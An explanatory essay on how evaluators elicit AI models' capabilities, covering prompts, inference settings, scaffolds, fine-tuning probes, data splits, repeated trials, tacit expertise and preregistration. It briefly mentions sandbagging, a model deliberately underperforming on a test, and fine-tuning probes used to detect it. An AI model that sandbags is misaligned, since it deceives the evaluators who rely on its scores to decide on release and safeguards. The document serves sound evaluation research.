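# Standard procedure and tacit expertise in eliciting the capabilities of AI models

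## What elicitation is, and what it means for a practice to be standardised or tacit

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to show what it can do. After a developer has trained the model, the people testing it choose the instructions, settings, software and amount of computing power for the test, and sometimes train the model further. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators do this to find out whether a model can, for instance, break into a computer network, because the answer affects whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

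The aim of elicitation is to make a model show a capability at the level the evaluation sets out to measure, which need not be the model's best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that nine countries and the European Union developed together, applies the term equally to tests of reliability and of typical performance in real use. Much of the disagreement about elicitation concerns how far a written procedure can replace the judgement of the person who carries it out.

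### One model, several scores

Strictly speaking, a language model is a mathematical function that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Anyone testing it has to decide what text goes in, how to pick a token from the probabilities, when to stop, and what to do with the result. The score depends on these choices.

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can read a server's log and identify the internet address behind the most failed logins. She has fifty logs and knows the right answer for each. Her first prompt, the text the model receives, contains only the log and the question, and the model gets 11 of the 50 right. When she rewrites the prompt to ask for a tally of every address before the answer, the model gets 17 right.

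Next she looks at the inference settings, which control how the model generates text. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, reasoning effort sets how much the model reasons before it answers, and the token limit caps the length of its output. On the longer logs, the token limit had cut the tally off halfway, and with a higher limit the score is 24.

Next she builds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Some sources call it a harness. Hers lets the model write a short program, runs it and returns the output, repeating this until the model submits an answer. The score rises to 40. The scaffold also saves a transcript of each run, which is a complete record of what the model received, wrote and did. She reads the transcripts of the ten failures and finds that in six of them her software had passed on only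 the first part of the log. A spurious failure like this has a cause that is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's capability. She fixes the fault, and the score rises to 46.

Last, she tries a fine-tuning probe, a short extra training run to find out whether a model has a capability that prompting did not reveal. She trains a copy of the model on a few hundred other logs with worked answers, then tests it again without tools. It gets 38 right, compared with 24 for the original model without tools. Either the model already had some ability that the prompts did not draw out, or the training taught it something new. Determining which is a separate problem. Evaluators also use these probes when they suspect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

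The elicitation method is the full combination of prompt, inference settings, scaffold, tools, budget and any extra training. A score without its method is incomplete, just as a boiling point is without the air pressure.

Real measurements can vary as much as the invented ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for hacking, cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the same frontier model's pass rates varied roughly fourfold when only the harness changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, reports a similar 2024 finding by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. METR found that differences in elicitation far outweighed differences between model versions on certain multi-step tasks involving tools.

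The effect can be much smaller when the questions are multiple-choice and only the wording of the standing instructions changes. *CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) ran several models through three such tests under harmless variations, such as an instruction to be concise or to follow a strict format. The standard deviation of a model's average score across the variations was between 0.63 and 2.63 points, depending on the model. That is small next to a fourfold range, but it can still reorder a leaderboard on which the top models are a point or two apart.

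### Capability as a maximum over methods

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Write *m* for an elicitation method and *S*(*m*) for the score it produces. A model's output varies from run to run, so *S*(*m*) is a random quantity, and E[*S*(*m*)] is its average over many repetitions. Let *M* be the set of methods that the evaluator allows. The model's capability relative to *M* is then

Cap(*M*) = the maximum of E[*S*(*m*)] over all *m* in *M*.

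The set *M* is practically endless, since any text can serve as a prompt. An evaluator tries some finite number of methods *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, and the best of these cannot beat the best of all:

max { E[*S*(*m*₁)], …, E[*S*(*m*ₖ)] } ≤ Cap(*M*).

Every finite search therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. Without further assumptions, no amount of testing can show that the model is incapable of doing better.

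A method's elicitation gap is the difference between the model's capability and the method's expected score, Cap(*M*) − E[*S*(*m*)]. Nobody observes Cap(*M*) directly, so evaluators usually find a better method and measure how much higher it scores, which gives a lower bound on the gap. In the log test, the first prompt's gap is at least 35 of the 50 tasks, ignoring chance variation.

The relevant capability depends on what *M* includes. In the example, it is about 24 for an amateur who types questions into a chat window and at least 46 for a team that can write its own scaffold. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* makes the same point about malicious actors, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. Under-elicitation means reporting a score well below what the model could reach with a method available to the people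 the test is concerned with, so the same score can be adequate for one threat and too low for another.

The inequality holds for expected scores, but an evaluator sees only measured ones. Suppose she tries twenty methods on fifty tasks, and each method has a true success rate of 50%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 63% on average, and she will overstate the model's capability if she reports it. Evaluators therefore improve their method on a tuning set, then use a separate evaluation set once to produce the reported score.

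Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, try to estimate how much a search for prompts has missed. They break prompts into minimal fragments, each of which measurably improves the model's performance, and assemble the best prompt they can from the fragments they have collected. To count the fragments they have not found, they borrow capture–recapture, a technique from ecology. If new draws keep turning up fragments already in the collection, few remain; if most fragments have turned up only once, many do. With *S* distinct fragments in hand, *f*₁ of them seen once and *f*₂ seen twice, the estimated total is

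*S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)).

If 40 fragments have been seen, ten of them once and five twice, the estimated total is 47.5, so seven or eight are probably still missing. A fitted curve is then used to estimate the missing score from the number of missing fragments. In back-tests, the prediction error was negligible up to eight fragments ahead.

This is better than stopping when the budget runs out, but the estimate covers only what the declared sources of fragments would eventually yield. The search excludes changes of tone or persona that do not break down into fragments, and an unseen fragment could still have an unusually large effect. The result is therefore still only a lower bound on what a wider set of methods could elicit.

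### The gap in units of training compute

A gap of thirty points on one test is hard to compare with a gap of ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It relies on the observation that models trained with more computation tend to score higher. The calculation has four steps:

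1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *T*, without the enhancement in question.
2. Measure its score *p\** with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the computation *T′* that training would need for a model to reach *p\** unaided.
4. Divide: the gain is *T′*/*T*.

In one of their cases, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote 100 candidate solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned copy acted as a checker, picking the solution most likely to be correct. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had no such help. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model used 26 times as much training computation as the smaller one, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training computation. They had to interpolate in another case, where about 200 times more training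 computation had raised a score by 20 points and a better way of training the checker raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, those 8 points are equivalent to multiplying the computation by 200^(8/20), or roughly 8.

Most of the enhancements surveyed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, while the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. The familiar range of "5 to 20x", which leaves out the gains above 20, comes from Epoch AI's web summary of the paper, published under the same title. The AI Security Institute repeats the range.

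Davidson and colleagues list most of the estimate's well-known weaknesses themselves. They ran no experiments and took their numbers from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. Any enhancement looks enormous where extra training computation hardly helps. On one mathematics benchmark, the logarithmic assumption gives a gain of 1.2 million, and they concede that some of these figures seem implausible. The unit is meaningless for agents, since a model without tools cannot browse the web at any size. A later forum analysis, *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, also lists problems with the metric and calls for experiments. The numbers come from GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries, so adding them as a constant to a current model's score would be a mistake.

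Their practical advice has held up better. They recommend treating a measured dangerous capability as a lower bound and setting the threshold for protective measures below the level that would cause concern, because people will keep finding enhancements after a test ends.

### Comparing models, and finding one model's best

An evaluator may want to know which of two models is better, or the most that one model can do. These aims need different degrees of standardisation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates grading outputs from generating them. Grading should always be the same across models, or differences between graders will be mistaken for differences between models. How strictly to fix the prompt and inference settings depends on the aim, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of what that model could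 do.

Suppose a second model takes the log test, and its developer trained it to call tools in a different format. It scores 29 with the existing scaffold and 45 with a scaffold built for it. The 29 is the relevant score for a company that will run either model through its existing software, while an official who wants to know whether the model could help an intruder needs the 45.

Song and colleagues define capability as an average over the range of reasonable prompts. This suits the company better than a maximum would, because the company's instructions to the model will change with every product update. Someone assessing misuse needs the maximum, since an attacker can discard ninety-nine failed prompts and keep the one that worked.

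Comparing two models at their best is awkward because the prompt cannot stay the same. Evaluators have to equalise the search for a good prompt instead, giving each model the same hours, attempts and computing budget. The result then depends partly on the searcher's skill, since a person who has spent a year with one model will probably get more out of it in an afternoon than out of the other. Evaluators also need to state whether they attribute the result to the model or to the system around it, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that any assessment behind a decision to restrict, buy or certify has to do this.

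### Tacit knowledge

What that person learned in a year may be hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to give the rule they follow. In the study of elicitation, the term needs a slightly wider sense that covers both know-how a practitioner cannot put into words and know-how the practitioner could put into words but has not. The difference matters because somebody should simply write down the second kind.

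In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins builds this difference into his classification of tacit knowledge, which has three kinds. He came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but has not been shared. Sometimes people are keeping it secret, and sometimes an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". For example, a developer's engineers may know that their model uses tools reliably only when the scaffold describes the tools in a certain format. Outside evaluators who do not know this will record repeated failures. The engineers could explain it in one sentence, but they may regard it as confidential or never think to mention it.

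Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Elicitation has no good example of it, since the work is mostly reading, typing and programming.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. Collins holds that the relational and somatic kinds can in principle be made explicit, while the collective kind cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. In his example of the master baker, a machine can do much of the baking but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The most likely counterpart in elicitation is the sense of what makes a fair test. A prompt may remind the model to check its work but may not give away the answer. Some evaluators would allow many of the hints between these extremes and others would not, and a newcomer learns which ones colleagues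 accept largely by watching them decide.

Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins infers something collective from evidence that people merely interact. If Turner is right, the shared sense of a fair test is a set of individual habits that have become roughly similar among colleagues, and we should expect more variation between teams. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, concentrates on relational tacit knowledge, which Collins treats as theoretically less interesting. Lynch's emphasis seems better suited to elicitation, given how much commercial developers keep to themselves.

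Collins observes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them, who in each case has to find someone who knows. An evaluator's report that some skill "only comes with experience" is therefore weak evidence that the skill can't be written down, because it may be that nobody has done so yet.

### Three tests for a standardised practice

A practice is standardised when someone can write it down, two competent teams that follow the text do the same thing, and an outsider can check from the records that they did.

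An instruction to set the token limit at 32,000 and log the value passes all of them. The AI Security Institute also advises its researchers to try every prompt technique that could improve performance. That advice is written down, but two competent teams following it would stop at different points. Neither could show that the other stopped too early, because neither knows the right score in advance. Sociologists of science call this circularity the experimenter's regress. An outsider could read in the records what each team tried, but not which ideas it never thought of.

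Two teams can follow the same practice exactly and still get slightly different scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests. A practice can also be checked without being uniform. The Network asks evaluators to document every change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect, which lets others inspect evaluators' judgements while leaving evaluators free to make them. A practice can pass all three tests and still be bad, for example if two teams follow the same poor prompt exactly.

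### Craft and automation

The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Its staff still spent two months standardising elicitation experiments across the institute, and they published a checklist. But they treat the more intuitive or creative elements as "evolving norms" shaped by a community of practitioners, and they observe that current methods carry over poorly from one model or task to another. That observation is the best argument for craft, because if the rules that worked on the last model fail on the next, someone has to notice the failure and improvise.

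Others expect protocols and automation to take over most of this. Much of what looks like craft is trying variations and keeping those that raise the score, and a program can do that faster, without boredom, and with a complete log. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already accepts prompt optimisation by a language model as an alternative to rewriting by hand. Spangher and colleagues report that their search matched existing optimisers or beat them by up to 14% across six benchmarks at equal budgets. They did not compare it with skilled people, though, and the search works only after somebody has chosen the score to maximise and where to look for improvements. A defender of automation can reply that these choices are few and that a protocol could settle them once for many tests.

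The same researchers have a second result that points in the opposite direction. They took about 1,200 concepts for judging texts and measured how well one language model could convey each concept to another model through labelled examples and a reconstructed prompt. The models could convey concepts that depend on local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. They could not convey others, such as "comic voice", and the trend across model sizes suggested that larger models would not fix this. Yet human judges reached moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with. People can evidently apply some standards consistently even though a prompt does not convey them from one model to another. The experiment did not include an evaluator's standards for a fair prompt or a spurious failure, and the dispute between craft and automation depends largely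 on whether those standards are also of this kind.

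## Data splits, baselines and records

Much of an elicitation experiment is ordinary laboratory procedure. The evaluator states the capability she wants to measure, sets a baseline and runs a pilot. She improves her method on one set of items, scores it on another, repeats the trials, and logs every change and its effect. The AI Security Institute covers most of these steps in its checklist for elicitation experiments. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests, known as AI 800-2, and opened the draft to public comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July 2026 that refers readers to both the checklist and the NIST draft for further detail.

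The documents agree closely, but the three groups did not reach their conclusions independently. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and according to NIST (2026) the preliminary consensus that emerged reflected many of the center's efforts. The documents' agreement is therefore evidence that a fairly small community has settled on a procedure, but only weak evidence that the procedure is the best one.

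### From the question to a pilot

The Network wants evaluators to decide why they are testing before how, and then to define the capability in precise, operational terms. The items written by the evaluator with the server logs test only whether a model can find the address behind the most failed logins, so she should define the capability that way and not claim afterwards to have measured skill at investigating break-ins. She also has to choose a statistic that suits her purpose. An average is right for typical performance, while a high-stakes risk assessment may need the best or worst case.

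The baseline is the score an evaluator compares other scores with. She uses the model's score under a plain method to measure what elicitation adds, and may use human experts' score on the same items to judge whether a score is high. The Network points out that a result of 10% could be strong or poor, depending on how people do. It adds that a human baseline also needs to be statistically robust, so three volunteers would not be enough.

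A pilot is a small run done to find faults before the expensive one. The Network suggests setting aside two to five items for manual experiments, and alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the setup works. It also recommends using these items to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores, because a provider may be serving a degraded copy of the model, such as one with its numbers rounded to save memory.

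A pilot on a few exploratory items cannot reliably show whether a model performs as well as its developer reported. Suppose the developer reports 80% accuracy and the evaluator has four exploratory items. A model with that accuracy will get two or fewer right 18% of the time, and a degraded model with a true accuracy of 60% will do so 52% of the time. The pilot will detect a model that fails every item, but it will often miss a loss of twenty percentage points. A larger check on the tuning items would be more informative and would still leave the evaluation set untouched.

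### Why the reported score needs fresh items

Tuning consists of changing the method, checking the score and keeping the changes that help. METR (2024) advised evaluators who had several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performed best. They could run every version, or only a few chosen for a stated reason, such as their results on a relevant benchmark. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but if evaluators report the score from the same run they used to choose it, that score will usually be too high, because chance probably helped the version come out on top.

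In the earlier example, the best of twenty equally good methods scored about 63%, although each had a true rate of 50%. That figure assumes independent errors, as when an evaluator scores each of twenty prompts on a separate set of 50 items. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, and one standard error here is about 7.1 points. With five prompts the best would score about 58%, and with a hundred about 68%.

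The inflation is smaller when all the prompts share the same 50 items, which is how most evaluators would run the comparison. Some sets of items happen to be easy, and an easy set raises every prompt's score together. Luck of this kind does not help one prompt to beat another. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same item, then the best of *k* equally good prompts will score about

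*p* + *c*ₖ σ √(1 − ρ),

where *p* is the true accuracy, σ is the standard error of one score, and *c*ₖ is the 1.87 from the example with twenty prompts. With ρ at 0.5 the best prompt scores about 59%. With ρ at 0.8, when the prompts mostly succeed and fail on the same items, it scores about 56%. If every prompt gets exactly the same items right, there is no inflation at all. The luck of the draw is still there, however. With ρ at 0.8, an easy or hard set of items moves the whole group of scores up or down with a standard error of about 6 points.

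Scoring the chosen prompt on new items removes the inflation, because those items were not used to select the prompt. The Network considers tuning and reporting results on the same data one of the most common and most damaging mistakes in elicitation.

In a safety evaluation, an inflated score errs on the side of caution, but the evaluator can no longer present it as a lower bound on the model's capability. The size of the error would also depend on how many prompts she had tried, so a model she had worked on for a month would look more dangerous than an equally capable one she had tested in a day.

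### Splitting a hundred items

As a starting point, the Network recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap: 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. For a benchmark of 100 items, that could mean 4, 72 and 24.

Suppose the evaluator follows the guidance exactly and the tuned method gets 12 of the final 24 right. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24), or 10.2 points, so the 95% interval is about ±20 points, from 30% to 70%. If officials had planned extra safeguards for any model above 60%, they could not tell from this result whether the model needed them.

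On a benchmark this small, the noise in the fresh score can outweigh the bias that the split removes. In the example of twenty equally good prompts with ρ at 0.5, the winner's score on the 72 tuning items will be about 8 points too high on average. Counting both this bias and chance variation, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the tuning score is about 9 points, while that of the score on the 24 fresh items is about 10. The fresh score is still the better one to report, because it is as likely to be low as high and its interval has the stated coverage.

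The Network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and that what typically matters is the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set. With a very large benchmark there is no need to spend 70–80% of it on tuning. The arithmetic suggests that absolute size matters at least as much for the evaluation set. Moving items from one set to the other involves a trade-off, shown here for true accuracies near 50% and ρ at 0.5:

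| Tuning items | Evaluation items | 95% margin on the final score | 95% margin on the difference between two prompts during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 | ±20 points | ±12 points |
| 48 | 48 | ±14 points | ±14 points |
| 24 | 72 | ±12 points | ±20 points |

A benchmark of a hundred items is too small to split into a tuning set that reliably identifies a good method and an evaluation set that measures precisely how good the method is. If 24% of the items go to the final evaluation, the benchmark needs about 400 items for a margin of error of ±10 percentage points and 1,600 for ±5.

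The Network also recommends power analysis, a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. If the power analysis conflicts with the percentages, an evaluator would do better to follow the power analysis. The problem is probably worst for agents, whose long tasks are expensive to write and run. The Network leaves the testing difficulties specific to agents to other documents.

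When data is scarce, statisticians often use cross-validation, in which they repeat the whole search several times and hold out a different part of the data each time. A program can do this, but a person tuning by hand cannot, because she remembers what she learned in earlier searches.

These steps take time and money. The Network does not settle which ones an evaluator with few resources should prioritize, and experts disagree about whether standards should require splits and pilots.

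### Repeating the trials

A model can get an item right once and wrong the next time, so the Network advises running several trials of each. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and objects that NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models, and the same agent frequently produced different outcomes under identical conditions. They call the findings preliminary and are recommending their own framework, but the case for repeated runs does not depend on that framework. A single run cannot distinguish an agent that scores 70% and always fails the same tasks from one that scores 70% but fails different tasks each time.

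How much repetition narrows the interval depends on where the uncertainty comes from. By the Princeton University researchers' account, the NIST draft separates the randomness in a model's answers from the chance involved in which items the test contains. For *n* items with *r* trials each, the variance of the score is

(*V* + *W*/*r*) / *n*,

where *V* is the variance of the model's true success rate from item to item, and *W* is the average variance of a single trial on a given item. More trials shrink only the *W* part.

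If the model has a 90% chance of success on half the items of this kind and a 10% chance on the other half, *V* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. With 24 items and one trial each, the margin is ±20 points. Five trials per item reduce it to ±17, and no number of trials can bring it below ±16. If the model instead had a 50% chance on every item, *V* would be zero and five trials would reduce the margin to ±9. Repeated trials are therefore worth paying for when the model is inconsistent on individual items, but the money is better spent on new items when the model reliably passes some and fails others.

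The right interval also depends on which accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The ±17 points apply to the wider population, which is the relevant one for someone worried about real intrusions. If the evaluator cared only about these 24 logs, the choice of items would no longer be a source of error, and with five trials the margin would be about ±5 points. NIST also uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks to illustrate a statistical model that accounts for differences between items. It reports that in many cases this method quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

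### Keeping the log

With 72 tuning items, the evaluator's log might begin like this:

| Change | Reason | Tuning score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: log and question only | Baseline | 16 of 72 | – |
| Ask for a tally of every address | Model was guessing from the last few lines | 25 of 72 | Keep |
| Raise the token limit | Nine tallies stopped halfway | 34 of 72 | Keep |
| Tell the model it is a security expert | A colleague's suggestion | 36 of 72 | Drop: the gain could easily be chance |

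Researchers tend to leave rows like the last one out of published papers. The AI Security Institute has its staff report both negative and positive results in consistent formats so that colleagues do not repeat the same experiments. Discarded rows also let an outsider count how many methods the evaluator tried and estimate how much of the best tuning score is due to luck.

The Network also asks for the model version, the provider, the exact code version and the full settings, and for a label on every run marking it as debugging, development or final. The labels matter if anyone later suspects that a debugging run touched the evaluation set.

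Sometimes the final run exposes a fault. For example, the scaffold may have cut off three of the 24 logs, and the evaluator can see that the failures are spurious. For debugging, the Network advises documenting the problem, considering a rerun of the affected part and recording the fix. But a rerun uses the evaluation set a second time, when the evaluator already knows more about it. It is probably fairest to publish both scores with an explanation.

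The surest way to keep an evaluator from tuning on the final items is to have somebody else hold those items. NIST (2026) offers this through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which is in its initial phase and tests volunteers' models on blind data in an environment that NIST controls.

### Preregistering a search

Preregistering a study means fixing the plan and filing it before collecting the data. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts this practice to AI evaluation. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that timestamps it. She then runs pilots, and if they expose a problem, she may adjust the plan as long as she documents the change. Her final report explains every departure from the plan.

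The main purpose of registration is to discourage selective reporting. A company can publish only the benchmarks its model does well on, or choose the most flattering metric. Drug companies once withheld unfavourable trials in much the same way. Carro and colleagues looked at recent system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's testing, and found very little about why the developers had chosen those tests or whether they had run others. Registration in medicine and other sciences has tended to reduce false positives, which is the best reason to expect it to help with AI. Carro and colleagues' six worked AI cases illustrate how to apply the protocol but do not measure whether it makes results more accurate.

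The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. Its definition requires evaluators to document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

Elicitation is hard to plan in advance because each step in a search depends on the result of the last. The evaluator raised the token limit after she saw nine tallies stop halfway, and she could not have put that in a plan filed before the first run. Carro and colleagues expect plans to change, and they allow an evaluator to return to an earlier phase or begin a new cycle. But if every step of a search counts as a deviation, the list of deviations just repeats the log, and the registered plan has constrained very little.

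A better approach is to register the rules of the search without fixing the sequence of steps. The evaluator can commit in advance to the capability, the split, the hours and attempts she will spend, the size of gain that justifies keeping a change, and a single final run with a named metric. She can write some steps as conditions, such as raising the token limit if more than 5% of outputs reach it. She can specify an automatic search more fully, because its program is already a complete rule for choosing the next prompt, even if nobody can predict which prompts it will choose.

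An untouched evaluation set prevents most score inflation, even if the search before it was erratic, but it doesn't stop a developer from making a dangerous capability look small. The developer can stop tuning early, run the final evaluation correctly and report a low score that contains no statistical error. Registering a minimum effort, such as forty hours and every technique on a named list, would at least let outsiders see that the developer had stopped short.

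### Baselines, items and ideas

Even with a complete plan, the evaluator must decide what a fair baseline is. In the original test of 50 logs, the scaffold raised the score from 24 to 40, a gain of 16. The gain was 29 when measured from her first prompt, which got 11 right. The smaller figure is a better measure of the scaffold's effect, because the first prompt was also held back by a token limit that was too low. Yet an evaluator who spends a week improving her baseline is already doing elicitation, and the AI Security Institute's call for an "appropriate baseline" does not specify when she should stop. If the question is what a scaffold adds for a competent user, the baseline should probably include the fixes that user would make within the first hour.

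She also has to judge which items are representative of real server logs, because random allocation only makes the 24 evaluation items a fair sample of the benchmark. This requires knowing what real intrusions look like. The same knowledge helps her decide when two items are too similar to go on opposite sides of the split. If ten logs come from one server, a prompt tuned on nine of them has an unfair advantage on the tenth. Dividing the logs by server would prevent this leakage but leave fewer independent items.

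Some items are wrong. The Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, penalised agents for correct solutions. When they kept only verified tasks, nearly every agent predicted its own failures more accurately. The Network recommends inspecting items by hand where possible, and a person who knows the subject will catch errors that don't show up in a statistical summary.

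The hardest choice is which changes to try. With 72 tuning items, the evaluator can reliably detect only improvements of about 12 points or more, and every extra attempt makes it more likely that the best score is due to chance. She therefore has to guess beforehand which few changes are likely to make a large difference.

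## Prompts and inference settings, chosen by hand or by automatic search

The prompt and the inference settings are the easiest parts of an elicitation method to change, so most evaluators start with them. A few years ago, improving the prompt's wording was often the quickest way to raise a score. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that for models that reason at length before answering, wording now adds little, while a reasoning setting or a set of worked examples can still change a score by about eight points.

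### What a file can fix

A prompt has up to four parts besides the test item. The system message contains standing instructions, such as the role the model should play. The template contains the task instructions, with blanks for the text of each item. The worked examples are items shown with their solutions. The answer format specifies how the model should set out its reply so that a program can read it. An evaluator can save all four parts in one file with a version number, and any team that loads the file will send the same text.

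She should test the answer format first, because a reply her software cannot read counts as a failure. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave nine models chess puzzles as text, listed every legal move, and asked for one of them in a fixed format. Muse Spark 1.2 still gave an illegal or unreadable answer 9% of the time. Bad formatting can cause such answers, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the format.

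Inference settings are even easier to record. Temperature, the token limit, top-p and top-k are all numbers; the last two restrict the choice of each token to the most probable candidates. Reasoning effort is usually a label such as "low" or "high", and a team that copies the label exactly may still be comparing models that write very different amounts before they answer. Lesort and colleagues set it to low on three of their models. For each chess move, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote 14 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna about 1,500 and Muse Spark about 8,200.

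Some instructions have to differ between models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes how eight reasoning models handle their earlier reasoning in a conversation. The evaluator's software has to remove that reasoning before sending the next request to DeepSeek-R1, but has to leave it in for Kimi K2 Thinking. A shared protocol that treats the two alike will mishandle one of them, so it needs separate instructions for each model, written by someone who knows what that model requires.

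### Why identical settings give different outputs

Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

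A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the output then follows from a different token. The evaluator cannot record the cause because she doesn't know who else was using the service.

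Batching adds noise, which an evaluator can average out by repeating the run. Quantisation, the rounding of a model's stored numbers to save memory, can lower the score on every run, so repeating the run will not reveal it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. They may offer different context lengths (the amount of text a model can take in), change their configuration without notice, or use the wrong chat template, the markers that show where the system message ends and the user's message begins. Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines avoid the provider's changes, but the Network considers degraded serving a particular risk for them too.

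The practical defence is to run the same items through a second provider. If the two copies of the model mostly succeed and fail on the same items (a correlation of 0.8), about 430 items are enough to estimate the difference between their scores to within ±3 points at 95% confidence. A three-point loss would matter on a leaderboard but could not be detected in a pilot on four items.

Variation between runs is often small by comparison. Lesort and colleagues ran one prompt three times on 559 puzzles, and the standard deviation of a model's score ranged from zero to 1.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned identical outputs each time.

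### How much wording still changes a score

Older studies found large effects from changing the prompt. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that open models could be highly sensitive to format changes that preserved a prompt's meaning, and argued that a single format can misrepresent a model's quality. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) showed that paraphrasing an instruction could change both scores and rankings. These results persuaded many researchers that an evaluation should use several prompts.

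The best-known technique of the period was to ask for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers first gave models worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, then found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could help. But the benefit was uncertain even then. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) reports that, with all models combined, the largest gain from worked examples on any benchmark was 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

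In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues retested the effect of asking a model to reason before answering, using six models and seven benchmarks. Five of the models did not reason first unless asked, and asking raised their average scores by 4 to 10 points. The sixth, o3-mini, had been trained to reason without being asked, so asking did not help, and its average fell from 73.2% to 72.7%.

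Ku's experiment on the US law school admission test had a similar result. It tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions with three prompts. The first just asked the model to answer, the second told it that it was an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong answers, and the third asked for a single letter and nothing else. No model's overall accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points between prompts, and none of the differences was significant. Turning off the reasoning phase in the two models that allowed it lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

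Five of Ku's models scored at least 96% under every prompt, which left them little room to improve. But two small models scored around 60%, and the choice of prompt had no significant effect on them either. One of the two had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a shorter test of 77 questions, where its accuracy ranged from 53% to 70%. The pattern disappeared on the longer test. An evaluator who had only the 77 questions could easily have written a rule for prompting that model and passed it on to colleagues.

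In the chess study, which was a harder test, Lesort and colleagues used six automatic methods to search for better prompts for each of eight models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark, the two that wrote at length before answering, solved about 32% of the puzzles with a one-sentence prompt, and no method significantly improved either score. Four of the other six models did improve. Two reasoning models are too few to settle the matter, but the result agrees with Ku's and is hard to explain by a ceiling effect when scores are this low.

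A prompt can still lower a reasoning model's score. When one of the methods added solved puzzles to the prompt, Luna's score fell from 31.7% to 23.2%, while Flash Lite's rose from 26.3% to 32.4%. The examples may have encouraged Luna to answer without thinking, but the experiment did not test this.

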